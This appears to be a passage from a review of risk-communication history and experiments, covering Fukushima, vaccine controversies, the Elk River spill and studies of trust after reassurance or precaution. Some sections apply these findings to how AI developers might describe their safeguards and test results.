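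Denmark took some of the mildest precautions in Europe, yet its government seems to have been the only one that environmentalists did not accuse of playing down the danger. It had given up its nuclear programme some years before, so it had no programme to protect. This is what the theory of rational updating predicts, but Denmark is only one country, and Danes may have had other reasons to believe their officials.

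### Fukushima and the limit for schools

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to the meltdown of three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The government's chief spokesman, Yukio Edano, said repeatedly that the reported radiation would have no immediate effect on health. Meanwhile, the authorities did not at once release the results from SPEEDI, a computer system built to forecast where the radiation would go and what doses people would receive.

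In April the education ministry allowed children to use school playgrounds with radiation of up to 3.8 microsieverts per hour, a level it derived from a limit of 20 millisieverts per year. The sievert measures radiation dose, and the usual limit for the public is 1 millisievert a year. A child who stood outside all year at the ministry's level would receive about 33 millisieverts, but the ministry assumed that children spent eight hours a day outdoors and that buildings cut the dose by 60% for the other 16. International guidance allowed governments to choose a limit between 1 and 20 millisieverts a year for people living in a contaminated area after an accident. The ministry chose the top of that range for children, who are more vulnerable to radiation than adults.

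Toshiso Kosako, a radiation safety expert appointed in March as an adviser to the prime minister, resigned over this decision at the end of April. *20 Millisieverts for Children and Kosako Toshiso's Resignation* (2012) includes his statement, in which he wrote that exposure to 20 millisieverts a year was rare even among Japan's 84,000 radiation workers. He argued that a normal school year called for a limit of 1 millisievert, or 5 in exceptional cases, and said he could not accept the ministry's figure either as a scholar or as a human being. He also demanded that the government publish the SPEEDI results. Kosako had earlier defended the state's position on radiation illness, testifying against atomic bomb survivors who wanted it to recognise more of their illnesses as radiation damage.

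The government replied that Kosako had misunderstood. Edano said he was confident the response was lawful and just (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2011), and The Hindu reported that the prime minister, Naoto Kan, said he was following the advice of the Nuclear Safety Commission. Parents were not satisfied. *Fukushima and Hiroshima* (Yamamoto, 2011) describes about 350 people from Fukushima crowding into a parliamentary building in Tokyo on 2 May and setting soil from a schoolyard in front of an official. Later that month the ministry adopted a target of 1 millisievert a year at school and offered to help pay for removing contaminated soil.

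The two sides disagreed about what risk was acceptable at least as much as about how large it was. A group of American doctors quoted by Time estimated that 20 millisieverts would give a child a 1 in 200 risk of cancer. An official could call that small because around four in ten people in rich countries develop cancer at some point anyway, while a parent could fairly call it intolerable because nobody had asked her to accept it and digging out contaminated soil could reduce it.

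Japanese trust in government fell by 26 points that year and trust in energy companies by 46, according to Edelman's *Credibility of Governmental Officials and CEOs Experience Biggest Drops Ever* (2012). Edelman, a public relations firm, had never surveyed the general population before, so these comparisons must rest on its older sample of well-off graduates who follow the news. The government's loss is harder to interpret because Japanese trust in charities and other non-governmental organisations, which had not run the reactors or set the limits, also fell by 21 points, and trust in government fell by 53 points in Brazil, which had suffered no nuclear accident. The fall for energy companies is better evidence, because it was much larger than the fall for any other Japanese industry that Edelman lists.

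The distrust also reached scientists who had nothing to do with running the plant. A review published by the International House of Japan (2026) describes how scorn for the "nuclear village", the close circle of nuclear experts, grew into a general mistrust of researchers, particularly over the setting of limits. One website listed academics who said people should not overestimate the risk, and called them government bootlickers. Tateno and Yokoyama (2013), in *Public anxiety, trust, and the role of mediators in communicating risk*, surveyed parents in four regions of Japan and concluded that their anxiety came from distrust of the government and uncertainty about the science rather than ignorance. That supports Sandman's view that explaining the hazard does little for people who are upset about something else. However, parents were surveyed only once, so some may have come to distrust the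 government because they were already anxious.

Opposition to nuclear power in Japan kept growing after the Fukushima meltdown. Pew Research Center's *Japanese Wary of Nuclear Energy* (2012) found that 70% of Japanese people wanted to rely on it less, far more than in the weeks after the accident. Distrust may not be the main reason for such a change. *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework* (Bearth and Siegrist, 2022) cites research in which acceptance of nuclear power fell after Fukushima more because people saw less benefit in it than because they saw more risk. In Germany, politicians had told voters that clean and affordable alternatives were within reach. Bearth and Siegrist also suspect that German leaders turned against nuclear power partly because they feared losing the public's trust, so policy may have changed in anticipation of distrust.

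### Two American vaccine decisions

Early in 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu virus that scientists linked to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and tests suggested that it had infected some 200 others on the base. In March President Gerald Ford announced a campaign to vaccinate everyone in the United States. Few of the experts involved thought a pandemic more likely than not, but a repeat of 1918 would have been so terrible that a modest chance seemed enough to justify the campaign. By August only about half of the Americans polled by Gallup said they meant to be vaccinated. More than 40 million people were vaccinated between October and December. The virus never spread beyond Fort Dix, and the government stopped the campaign in December because the vaccine appeared to be causing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, in about one in 100,000 recipients.

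The 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign in the United States, often cited as the classic false alarm, involved two errors: a false alarm about the virus and a missed risk from the vaccine. Any distrust that followed might have come from either. The absence of an epidemic that winter does not prove that the alarm was foolish, since a threat with a modest probability usually does not materialise. In their 1978 review for the government, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised the experts for overconfidence in theories based on meagre evidence. They also criticised officials for treating the decisions to make the vaccine and to inject it as one. The government could have stockpiled the doses and waited to see whether the virus spread, which would have kept most of the protection and made the false alarm much less harmful.

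The second decision was a precaution presented as a reassurance. In 1999, several childhood vaccines contained thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative. The Food and Drug Administration added up the doses and found that some infants could receive more mercury than one federal guideline allowed, though that guideline was for a different mercury compound. In July, the Public Health Service and the American Academy of Pediatrics asked manufacturers to remove thimerosal as soon as possible. They said they had no evidence of harm, and the academy added that the change would make safe vaccines even safer.

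A reasonable parent might wonder why anyone would hurry to remove thimerosal from vaccines if it was harmless. Campaigners who believed that vaccines caused autism took the decision as an admission of harm, and kept citing it after the Institute of Medicine concluded in 2004 that the evidence was against any such link. Some hospitals also misread the decision. The two bodies behind it had advised delaying the first hepatitis B injection only for babies whose mothers did not carry the virus, but these hospitals stopped giving it to any newborns, including those at real risk. In 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of thimerosal, endorsed its removal from the flu vaccines that still contained it.

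It is unclear whether the 1999 announcement made ordinary parents more frightened, because nobody seems to have asked the same people before and after it. Some parents were already worried because a British paper had linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism the year before, although that vaccine never contained thimerosal. Saying nothing would also have been risky, since a journalist who later discovered the FDA's calculations could have accused the agency of a cover-up. Experiments that vary the wording of vaccine messages can separate these effects better than the history can.

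### Dust in New York and drinking water in West Virginia

The collapse of the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 covered lower Manhattan in dust. One week later Christine Todd Whitman, head of the Environmental Protection Agency, said she was glad to reassure New Yorkers that their air was safe to breathe. In August 2003 the agency's Inspector General found that it had not had enough data for such a sweeping statement. When Whitman made the statement, the agency lacked monitoring results for several pollutants, including fine particles, and more than a quarter of the dust samples it had collected contained asbestos above its 1% benchmark. The Inspector General also found that White House officials had persuaded the agency to add reassuring passages to its press releases and remove cautionary ones.

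Whitman has said that she was speaking about the city's air generally and that the agency told workers on the rubble to wear respirators. The distinction matters because those workers had by far the heaviest exposure and have suffered much of the illness since. But "safe to breathe" does not distinguish the rubble from the rest of the city, and residents returning to dusty flats had no reason to think the statement excluded them. This reassurance failed later, when the illnesses and the Inspector General's findings came to light. The Inspector General reviewed the agency's evidence and press releases but not what New Yorkers thought of the agency before the attack, so the size of any loss of trust is unknown.

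In West Virginia, officials had to qualify their reassurance within days. On 9 January 2014, a tank belonging to Freedom Industries leaked thousands of gallons of MCHM, a coal-washing chemical, into the Elk River just above the intake for Charleston's tap water. The water company told about 300,000 people not to drink the water or wash in it. Toxicologists knew very little about MCHM. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used a few animal studies to set a level of one part per million, below which it did not expect harm, and officials began lifting the ban on 13 January. Two days later, the CDC advised pregnant women to consider drinking something else until the chemical was undetectable. Some were already drinking tap water again. Freedom Industries then disclosed that the tank had also held a second chemical.

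Residents could also still smell the chemical while being told that the water was fine, because MCHM has an odour of liquorice at concentrations far below one part per million. When health officials surveyed households three months after the spill, fewer than half thought the water was safe, though there was no survey from before the leak to compare this with. Later animal research by the National Toxicology Program supported the CDC's level, which suggests that reassurance can fail even when it is accurate. The officials were probably about right, but they had spoken before they had the evidence to show it and then appeared to change their minds.

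### Denmark withdraws a vaccine

Danish health officials were more open about their reasons in 2021, when evidence emerged that AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine could cause rare but dangerous blood clots. They paused its use on 11 March and dropped it from the national programme on 14 April, making Denmark the first country to drop it. They put the risk at about one in 40,000. They said that the vaccine was effective, that other countries might reasonably keep using it, and that Denmark could manage without it because infections were low and it had other vaccines.

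The pause does not seem to have frightened people away from vaccination altogether. Sønderskov, Dinesen and Østergaard surveyed Danes during the pandemic and found that willingness to be vaccinated held up after the pause. By September, more than 70% of the whole population had been fully vaccinated. Willingness and uptake are not the same as trust in the authorities, but they would probably have dropped if trust had collapsed.

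Denmark had two advantages that were missing in Cumbria. Danes trusted their health authorities before the pandemic, and anyone worried by the announcement about one vaccine could have another. A less trusted government, or one with only one vaccine, might have had a worse result from the same announcement.

### Patterns across the cases

| Episode | Message | Knowledge at the time | What followed | Evidence on trust |
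|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumbria, 1986 | The sheep ban will last three weeks | Caesium studied on clay, not on peat | Restrictions until 2012 | Interviews afterwards only |
| Fukushima schools, 2011 | 20 millisieverts a year is acceptable | Top of the international range; forecasts unpublished | An adviser resigned and the ministry set a lower target | Trust in government down 26 points in a year, among well-off graduates |
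| Swine flu, 1976 | Everyone should be vaccinated | One cluster of cases | No pandemic; some vaccine injuries | About half intended to take part; no later comparison |
| Thimerosal, 1999 | No evidence of harm, but remove it | Mercury doses above one guideline | Some hospitals overreacted; campaigners saw an admission | None known |
| New York air, 2001 | The air is safe to breathe | Results missing for several pollutants | Critical Inspector General's report in 2003 | None known from before |
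| Elk River, 2014 | The water is usable below one part per million | A few animal studies | New advice for pregnant women two days later | Fewer than half of households thought the water safe; no baseline |
| Danish vaccine, 2021 | Rare, serious side effect; we will stop using it | Good evidence of a link | High uptake of other vaccines | Willingness to be vaccinated held up |

The most common fault is to state more certainty than the evidence supports, often by treating a failure to find danger as proof that there is none. American blood banks did this early in the AIDS epidemic. *Improving Risk Communication*, a book by the US National Research Council, says in its chapter *Problems of Risk Communication* that until 1982 they called the blood supply safe when all anyone knew was that nobody had convincingly demonstrated a risk. They feared that donors would stay away. The scientists in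 Cumbria made a different mistake by applying good evidence to the wrong type of soil. AI developers risk a similar mistake when they test a model under one set of conditions and then vouch for how it will behave under others.

Ignored local knowledge is prominent only in the Cumbria case, though what residents could smell in the Elk River water is a smaller example. Such knowledge matters most when the public has relevant experience. Cumbrian farmers knew about sheep and could tell that the experts did not. Few people have comparable knowledge of how an AI model works, but teachers, nurses and programmers can see how one behaves in their own jobs, and they may judge a developer's wider claims by whether the developer gets those details right.

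Officials withheld or toned down information at Sellafield, in Fukushima and in New York, but they do not always do so to deceive. After a chemical release from Union Carbide's plant at Institute, West Virginia, in 1985, the company had to decide what to make public. According to the same National Research Council chapter, communication advisers usually recommend releasing everything quickly, while lawyers recommend saying as little as possible in case the matter goes to court. Pride alone may also lead officials to withhold information. In *When the facts are just not enough*, Reynolds (2011), who worked at the CDC, cites research on the 2001 anthrax attacks in which officials lost credibility because they gave mixed messages, were arrogant about sharing information and were unwilling to admit what they did not know.

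### The trouble with choosing cases by how they ended

Nearly all of these episodes are famous because something went wrong. When an official correctly says that the water is safe, the statement does not usually lead to an inspector general's report or a sociological study. This makes it risky to infer causes from what the failures have in common. Suppose officials make 500 reassuring statements, 400 of them overconfident and 100 careful, and a tenth of each kind end in a loss of trust. A historian who collects the 50 failures will find that 40 were overconfident. She may conclude that overconfidence destroys trust, although in this example it made no difference. To find that out, she would also need to examine the 450 statements that did not end in a loss of trust.

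Hindsight also makes the scientists' confidence look like arrogance, because we now know that their prediction was wrong for Cumbria's soil. If the caesium had cleared in three weeks, the same statements might have seemed like calm leadership.

The best protection against selection bias is to choose cases before knowing how they turned out. Renn came close by comparing European governments after a single accident, so the comparison included Denmark's uneventful experience as well as the failures. Following a population for longer also helps, because trust can recover, and a history that ends soon after an accident can make the loss look permanent. The Japanese public lost confidence in nuclear power after a fatal accident at a fuel plant in Tokai in 1999, regained much of it over the next few years, and lost it again after Fukushima.

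Even in a well-chosen case, surveys taken before and after an event cannot separate the effect of what people were told from the effect of the event itself. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so trust in the energy industry would have fallen steeply even if every official had been completely candid. The surveys cannot show how much of the 46-point drop candour might have prevented.

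## Experiments on reassurance, precaution and openness

Experimenters can keep a hazard the same and vary only the message that randomly assigned groups receive, so any difference between the groups that is too large for chance must come from the message. To compare results across different scales, they often use Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. At 0.2, a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

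Most of the experiments below questioned people within minutes, and only two of them examined what happens when later news contradicts a reassurance.

### Strong and weak denials

In 2012 the psychologists Cornelia Betsch and Katharina Sachse tested whether a strong denial that a vaccine causes harm calms people more than a weak one. The strong denial stated that there was no evidence of harm, and the weak one that there was only sporadic evidence. Just after reading, people who saw the strong denial thought the vaccine riskier than people who saw the weak one. This result only compares the two denials, and an accusation that nobody answers might worry people more than either.

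One likely reason is that people expect any vaccine to have a few side effects. Someone who says there is no evidence of any seems ignorant or determined to persuade, while someone who mentions a few reports is easier to believe about the rest because they have conceded something. The strong denial also did more harm when it came from a drug company than from a government body. People may think companies deny most firmly when they have something to hide, or they may move away from an overconfident speaker's position, as on Sandman's seesaw.

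Other experiments support using firm statements. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* compared 163 people who read about the agreement among medical scientists with 43 who did not. Those who read about it believed less strongly in a link between vaccines and autism (*d* = 0.55) and saw less risk in vaccines (*d* = 0.31). The autism result is the firmer of the two. The published table marks the difference in perceived risk as significant, but with such a small control group, that difference is only about one and a half times its standard error and could easily be chance.

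A larger experiment used real official wording. In November 2025 the CDC replaced a web page saying that vaccines do not cause autism with one saying that a link could not be excluded. Robert Böhm, Betsch and others showed 2,989 American adults the old page, the new page or neither. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026), people who read the new page considered vaccines riskier, were less willing to get vaccinated and trusted the agency less. The effect was similar across political views.

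The new page offered little reassurance, but it also went beyond expressing uncertainty. CIDRAP's *Words matter*, a news report from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, quotes the page's claim that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link. That accusation alone may reduce trust in the agency, so the experiment is good evidence about this page but weaker evidence about hedging in general.

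Betsch worked on both the 2012 and the 2026 experiments, and her view reconciles them. In the University of Erfurt's *New study*, she says that speakers should express only as much uncertainty as the evidence warrants. A firm denial of a link between vaccines and autism is accurate because many large studies have looked for one and not found it. The wording of a hedge probably matters too, since "only sporadic evidence" implies that any harm is rare, while "not ruled out" leaves open how common it could be.

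### Does correcting a myth strengthen it?

A correction denies a specific false claim. In the 2000s, some psychologists warned that corrections could spread the claims they were meant to refute. Ian Skurnik and colleagues reported that people who read a leaflet of "myths" and "facts" about the flu vaccine soon remembered some of the myths as facts. The proposed explanation was that the leaflet made the myths familiar, and that people take familiar statements to be true.

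Brendan Nyhan and colleagues found a different problem in an experiment with American parents, published in 2014. Parents who read a correction of the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism believed the claim less afterwards, but those who had been most hostile to vaccines also became less willing to vaccinate a future child. Perhaps they defended their general opinion by thinking of other objections. The correction did lower the perceived risk it addressed, so this is not backfire in any of the three senses used here.

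Later researchers mostly failed to find such effects. Nyhan and Jason Reifler had reported a similar drop in willingness to have the flu vaccine among people worried about its side effects, but Kathryn Haglin repeated the experiment and found no such drop. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people, and no correction made people believe the false claim more. Zhang and colleagues found that fact-checks attached to vaccine misinformation improved people's attitudes to vaccines. Nyhan has since concluded that corrections rarely backfire.

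The early results may have been partly luck. A study that tests the effect of four messages on three outcomes in three groups of parents makes 36 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, it should produce nearly two statistically significant results on average even if none of the messages has any effect. A surprising effect in one subgroup therefore justifies repeating the experiment but not giving up on correcting false claims.

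A more lasting finding from the 2014 experiment is that people can accept a correction without changing their plans. A developer that refutes a false rumour about its model can expect fewer people to believe the rumour, but the people it persuades may still not trust the company or want to use the model.

### Precautions as signs of danger

Officials can also try to reassure people by taking precautions. These might calm people by showing that someone is looking after them, or alarm them by suggesting that the danger is real. In *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, Wiedemann and Schütz (2005) tested which happens with the electromagnetic fields from mobile phones and their masts. Scientists had not established that these fields harm health, but could not rule it out.

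In their first experiment, 246 people at the University of Innsbruck in Austria read that an international commission considered existing limits on exposure adequate. Most also read about one of three precautions:

- The commission nevertheless recommends keeping exposure as low as possible.
- Many communities demand that masts stay away from schools, day care centres and hospitals.
- Switzerland has made its limits ten times stricter in places where people spend long periods.

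People who read about a precaution felt more threatened by "electrosmog" than those who did not. The differences between the texts accounted for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. In this experiment, the precautions backfired immediately, but the researchers did not measure trust.

A second experiment, with 84 people, did measure trust. Some participants read that many local authorities wanted residents to have a say in where masts went. Reading this immediately lowered their trust in the protection of public health by about half a standard deviation, but did not make them feel significantly more threatened. The result raises some doubt about Sandman's advice to give angry people a share in decisions, though these participants were not angry and nobody offered them a share in a decision.

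The wording of the texts limits what we can learn about safeguards from the two experiments. Several texts described demands for protection rather than protection already in place. In the Swiss example, Austrian readers learned that limits in neighbouring Switzerland were ten times stricter than the standard ones, which could itself cause unease. Readers may have reacted to the disagreement between authorities as much as to the precautions.

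Later experiments gave mixed results. *The Public's Reactions to Precaution* (Böhmert, 2018) reports that a 2006 study by Wiedemann and others found no effect on trust. *When precaution creates misunderstandings* (Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in nine countries that only partly supported the prediction that precautions raise perceived risk, and found no sign that they calm people.

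*A systematic review of health risk communication about EMFs from wireless technologies* (Boehmert, Freudenstein and Wiedemann, 2019) combined the experiments in a meta-analysis. On average, information about precautions raised the perceived risk of phones by 0.16 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.26) and of masts by 0.17 (0.10 to 0.24). Both intervals exclude zero, so the effect is probably real, but it is small. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, it is about a quarter of a point.

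A rise this small may not matter much. In Böhmert's own experiments, people who read precautionary advice were no more anxious afterwards, and had no more symptoms when they sat near a fake Wi-Fi antenna. The advice may still affect behaviour. He cites a Swiss experiment in which 54% of those who received it tended to change how they used their phones over the next two weeks, compared with 35% of those who received the same booklet without it. That would be a benefit if electromagnetic fields turned out to be harmful. Precautions may also not be what worries people, since a brochure on any topic may suggest that there is something to worry about. *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?* mentions a study in which people tended to become more worried after reading any brochure on the subject, including those with only technical information.

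The two most recent experiments concern 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, and gave people advice on what they could do themselves, such as keeping calls short. Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2025), in *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?*, surveyed 1,448 people in Germany and Greece. The advice did not significantly increase worry in either country, but Germans who read it rated phones as more dangerous for someone who takes no precautions (3.56 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.21 among those who did not read it). In both countries, trust in radiation authorities was slightly higher among those who read the advice, though neither difference was statistically significant.

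Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2026), in *RF-EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, added a third text for a new sample of 2,169 people. It included the advice and explained the difference between prevention, which deals with known dangers, and precaution, which deals with possible ones. The researchers hoped the explanation would stop people from inferring a danger from the advice.

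| Average answer, from 1 to 7 | Basic facts | Facts and advice | Facts, advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about phones and masts | 3.31 | 3.44 | 3.61 |
| Danger if you take no precautions | 3.90 | 4.26 | 4.34 |
| Danger if you take precautions | 3.05 | 3.14 | 3.27 |
| Trust in radiation authorities | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.37 |
| Confidence that you can reduce your exposure | 4.54 | 5.08 | 5.09 |

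Compared with the basic facts, the advice significantly increased worry only when it came with the explanation. Böhmert had found something similar when he explained why the recommended measures work. A long explanation may make people think harder about the danger, or they may take its length as a sign that the danger is serious. None of the texts significantly changed trust.

These results are more consistent with the older ones than they appear. Worry was still slightly higher with the advice than without it, and the margin of error allows for a rise close to the earlier average. The increase in the second row of the table is hardly a failure, since advice to take precautions implies that not taking them is worse. Wording also mattered far less than where people lived. Greeks scored 1.75 points higher than Germans on worry, about 13 times the difference the advice made.

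Eggeling-Böcker and her co-authors suggest that personal advice gives people a sense of control, while stricter limits or other official measures leave them dependent on other people's decisions. The increase in confidence fits this explanation, which resembles Witte's point that a threat needs a remedy. But nobody has compared the two kinds of precaution in one experiment, and the older studies also differed in their samples and wording.

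### Openness, acceptance and trust

During the Covid-19 pandemic, health authorities risked discouraging vaccination if they were open about a vaccine's drawbacks. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) compared vague messages with messages that openly described a vaccine's good or bad features, in experiments with more than 13,000 people, about half of them Danes and half Americans. Open descriptions of bad features lowered acceptance of the vaccine but raised trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not raise acceptance, and it immediately lowered trust and led to more belief in conspiracy theories.

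Officials can choose whether to be open about a vaccine's drawbacks, but not whether it has them, so this result is not quite the trade-off between acceptance and trust that people often describe. On this evidence, an official with bad news gains little by being vague. Lower acceptance does harm when people refuse a vaccine whose benefits clearly outweigh the disclosed drawbacks, but if a vaccine is less effective than people had assumed, some of them have good reason to wait for another.

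Polished persuasion sometimes works better than vagueness. In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) started with a page from Britain's National Health Service that encouraged vaccination and called the Covid-19 vaccines safe and effective. They rewrote it to present vaccination as a choice, give figures for benefits and side effects, admit uncertainties and correct likely misunderstandings. In April 2021 they recruited 2,928 unvaccinated British adults and showed each of them the original, the balanced version or a lightly edited one.

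Readers trusted the balanced version about as much as the original, with average ratings of 5.39 and 5.28 out of 7 (*d* = 0.08). The data were about five times as likely if the two versions were equally trusted as if they were not. Intentions to get vaccinated were also the same for both versions. But people who already doubted the vaccines trusted the balanced version more and were less angered by it. Only the most enthusiastic 14% trusted the original slightly more. An organisation that tests its messages on its own supporters could therefore conclude that one-sided messages work best, and alienate the doubters it most needs to reach.

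In Kerr and colleagues' second experiment, on nuclear power, readers trusted the persuasive text less than the balanced one, yet they supported nuclear power more after reading it. A company that cared only about short-term policy support would therefore choose the persuasive text. Neither experiment named the source of the message, so they cannot show how the effect would change if readers knew that the text came from a company with a commercial interest.

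The usual argument for accepting a short-term loss is that trust will bring benefits later. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* makes this argument about Petersen's findings, citing revaccination and the next health crisis. Those benefits are uncertain. In *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science* (2025), researchers raised trust in science by 0.49 standard deviations among about half of some 1,700 participants. Those participants were then slightly less willing to get vaccinated than the others (*d* = 0.17). Trust in science in general may affect this decision less than trust in the authority recommending the vaccine, and trust raised in a few minutes may not have the same effect as trust built over years. Still, these experiments have not confirmed the prediction that openness will eventually increase acceptance.

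There is better evidence that openness protects trust when things go wrong. In one experiment during the pandemic, people received a government representative's announcement about how well a Covid-19 vaccine worked, either stated with certainty or with an admission of uncertainty. They then received conflicting information. The confident version backfired at this later stage, with trust in government and intention to get vaccinated both falling more among those who had received it (*d* = 0.34 for each, confidence interval 0.12 to 0.56).

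Another team gave 2,165 British adults figures for a hypothetical vaccine in December 2020, some with a range of uncertainty and some without. Stating the range did not make people doubt the figures or put them off the vaccine. When the results turned out worse than expected but still inside the range, people who had seen the range kept more of their confidence in the vaccine. In both experiments, the bad news was part of the study and harmed nobody. A real failure would bring victims, news coverage and arguments about blame, so the protection might be weaker.

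### When a developer announces safeguards

None of these experiments tested a company announcing safeguards for its own product. The closest case is the drug company in Betsch and Sachse's work, which denied a harm without describing any safeguards. The conditions under which reassurance backfired may still apply to an AI developer, some much better than others.

The condition closest to the situation of AI developers is the one in which a speaker with money at stake denies a risk more strongly than the evidence supports. A developer profits from its model, as a drug company profits from its vaccine, and it can test only a small part of what the model might do. "Our model cannot help anyone build a weapon" is a strong denial based on limited evidence. "In our tests, experts got little useful help from it" is a weaker claim and probably more believable. One difference is that people have long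 experience of medicines with side effects, which gives them a reason to disbelieve a claim of no risk. Fewer people have a comparable expectation about AI, so some may accept the strong denial, at least until something goes wrong.

Announcing a safeguard may also tell people about a danger they had not considered. A statement that a model is safe but has extra protection against misuse by terrorists is structured like the Innsbruck text, in which limits were adequate but the commission still recommended less exposure. The phone experiments suggest that any rise in worry would be small. The rise might be larger for AI, because a model helping terrorists is a more vivid danger than a weak electromagnetic field, or smaller, because many people have already heard far worse predictions about AI.

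A rise in worry could be justified. Phone users who took official advice as proof of danger were probably wrong, since the authorities had found no established harm. But if a developer adds a safeguard because its model did something dangerous in testing, people are right to infer that the model can be dangerous. Telling them what the developer found would be more useful than assuring them that the safeguard is purely precautionary, because it would help them judge how great the danger is.

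The reassuring results on 5G apply less easily to AI. Advice about keeping calls short gave people something to do, which may be why it caused little worry. Parents who switch on a chatbot's controls for children can also do something themselves. But only a developer can check its own security or filter its model's answers to strangers. Most AI safeguards are therefore closer to the official limits in the older studies, which left people dependent on others.

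Petersen's finding that vagueness lowers trust plausibly applies to statements such as "we take safety extremely seriously". It is less clear whether openness would raise trust in a developer. Danish and American health authorities exist to protect the public, so people can take an admission of side effects as a sign that they are doing their job. A developer that publishes alarming test results might earn trust in the same way, or people might see it as boasting. Acceptance also means something different for AI, because people can refuse a vaccine after reading about its drawbacks but cannot opt out of living alongside an AI system that other people use.

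The experiments on statements that are later contradicted may matter most to developers, because their models change every few months and attackers keep looking for ways around their safeguards. A developer prepares the public for a failure by saying that its filter blocked 95 of 100 attempts in testing, but not by saying that the filter prevents misuse. But a stated range protects trust only while results stay inside it. Developers can calculate such a range for a filter's failures, but not for the chance of losing control of an AI system.

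## Experiments on fear, expert error and false alarms

Slovic's claim that trust is easier to destroy than to create rests partly on a study he ran with three colleagues. They showed 103 students 45 imaginary news items about a nuclear power plant and asked how much each would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Twenty-six items were good news, such as careful staff training, and 19 were bad, such as falsified records. Half the students gave the strongest rating to the news that people near the plant were in worse health than average, but only 18.3% gave it to the news that they were in better health. The most effective good news was that a board of local citizens had the power to close the plant, but only 38.4% gave it the strongest rating.

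The choice of items may exaggerate the asymmetry. Much of the bad news was scandalous, including an official who lied to the government and employees who were drunk at work, while most of the good news described what anyone would expect of a well-run plant. In the two health items, neighbours' poor health is some evidence of a radiation leak, but their good health is hardly evidence of anything, since nobody expects a nuclear plant to make people healthier.

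### Single events and lasting rules

Slovic reported only how many students chose the strongest rating. In *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry* (2005), White and Eiser reanalysed all the ratings. On a scale from −7 to +7, bad news averaged −4.73 and good news +3.07, according to Eiser and White's working paper, so bad news still lowered trust more than good news raised it. This asymmetry was weaker for news about a policy, such as a training programme, than for news about a single event, such as an accident. They then ran their own study with clearer examples of each. The table gives the average size of the change in trust, ignoring its direction.

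| | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Single events, Slovic's data (maximum 7) | 2.50 | 5.10 |
| Policies, Slovic's data (maximum 7) | 3.64 | 4.35 |
| Single events, new study (maximum 3) | 0.83 | 1.55 |
| Policies, new study (maximum 3) | 1.69 | 1.68 |

In the new study, a good policy raised trust as much as a bad one lowered it, but a bad event lowered trust nearly twice as much as a good one raised it. Only about 36 people made these ratings, though Slovic's larger data set points the same way. If the result holds for AI, a developer would lose more trust from one accident than it would gain from one model passing its tests.

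White and Eiser also presented their items as news about drug companies. In the working paper, good news about this industry raised trust more than bad news lowered it. The published article reports this reversal only for news about policies. People see the drug industry less negatively than nuclear power and also consider it less dangerous, so the comparison cannot show which difference matters. Eiser and White also describe an experiment on food colourings, which suggests that prior attitudes matter. Bad news outweighed good news only among people who already had a poor opinion of colourings.

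Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, found that people who distrusted the nuclear or food industry trusted it less than other people did after both good and bad news. The asymmetry between good and bad news also appears outside nuclear power. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found it when they asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Conchie and Burns (2008), in *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, found something similar among 393 student nurses, whose trust in managers fell more when managers kept quiet about risks at work than it rose when managers were open about them.

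A developer's existing reputation may therefore matter as much as the latest news about it. Public attitudes may also differ by how AI is used, so the same company might easily gain trust from good news about a tutoring program and lose it from bad news about a military one.

### Mistakes that people forgive

In one experiment, 64 people each judged eight events, including the faulty warning system that raised trust in a nuclear plant's managers. The events were an open and a concealed version of a hit, a miss, a false alarm and an all clear. In the concealed false alarm, managers evacuated the staff because of a suspected fire and never told the neighbours. In the open miss, managers ignored a corroding tank, which then released toxic material, and they admitted in a press statement that they had been wrong to ignore it.

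The concealed miss lowered trust far more than any other event. Trust fell much less after the open miss, despite the toxic release. The concealed false alarm did not lower trust, and the open false alarm raised it more than the open hit did.

On average, open events raised trust by 0.22 points and concealed ones lowered it by 0.80, while judgments of danger raised it by 0.37. Eiser and White give −1.96 as the average for judgments of safety, but this must be a slip or come from a different calculation. The open and concealed figures give an average of −0.29 across all eight events, so if the four judgments of danger averaged +0.37, the four judgments of safety must have averaged about −0.95. Judgments of safety lowered trust on either figure.

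People showed more trust after a false alarm than after a correct one, even though the managers were equally cautious in both cases. Some of the extra trust may reflect relief, because a false alarm means the plant is in order, while a correct alarm means something was wrong. The experiment also had only one example of each kind of event, so details of the stories could have affected the results.

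White and Eiser (2006), in *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers*, reported this "False Alarm Effect" from two experiments. Later evidence supports their general theory better than this particular effect. White and Johnson (2010), in *The Intuitive Detection Theorist (IDT) Model of Trust in Hazard Managers*, combined three experiments and four surveys by two research teams. Accuracy, caution and openness all mattered, and together they explained an average of 43% of the variation in trust. But the interactions among the three qualities were weak and contradictory, so it is doubtful that openness protects trust more after a false alarm than after any other mistake.

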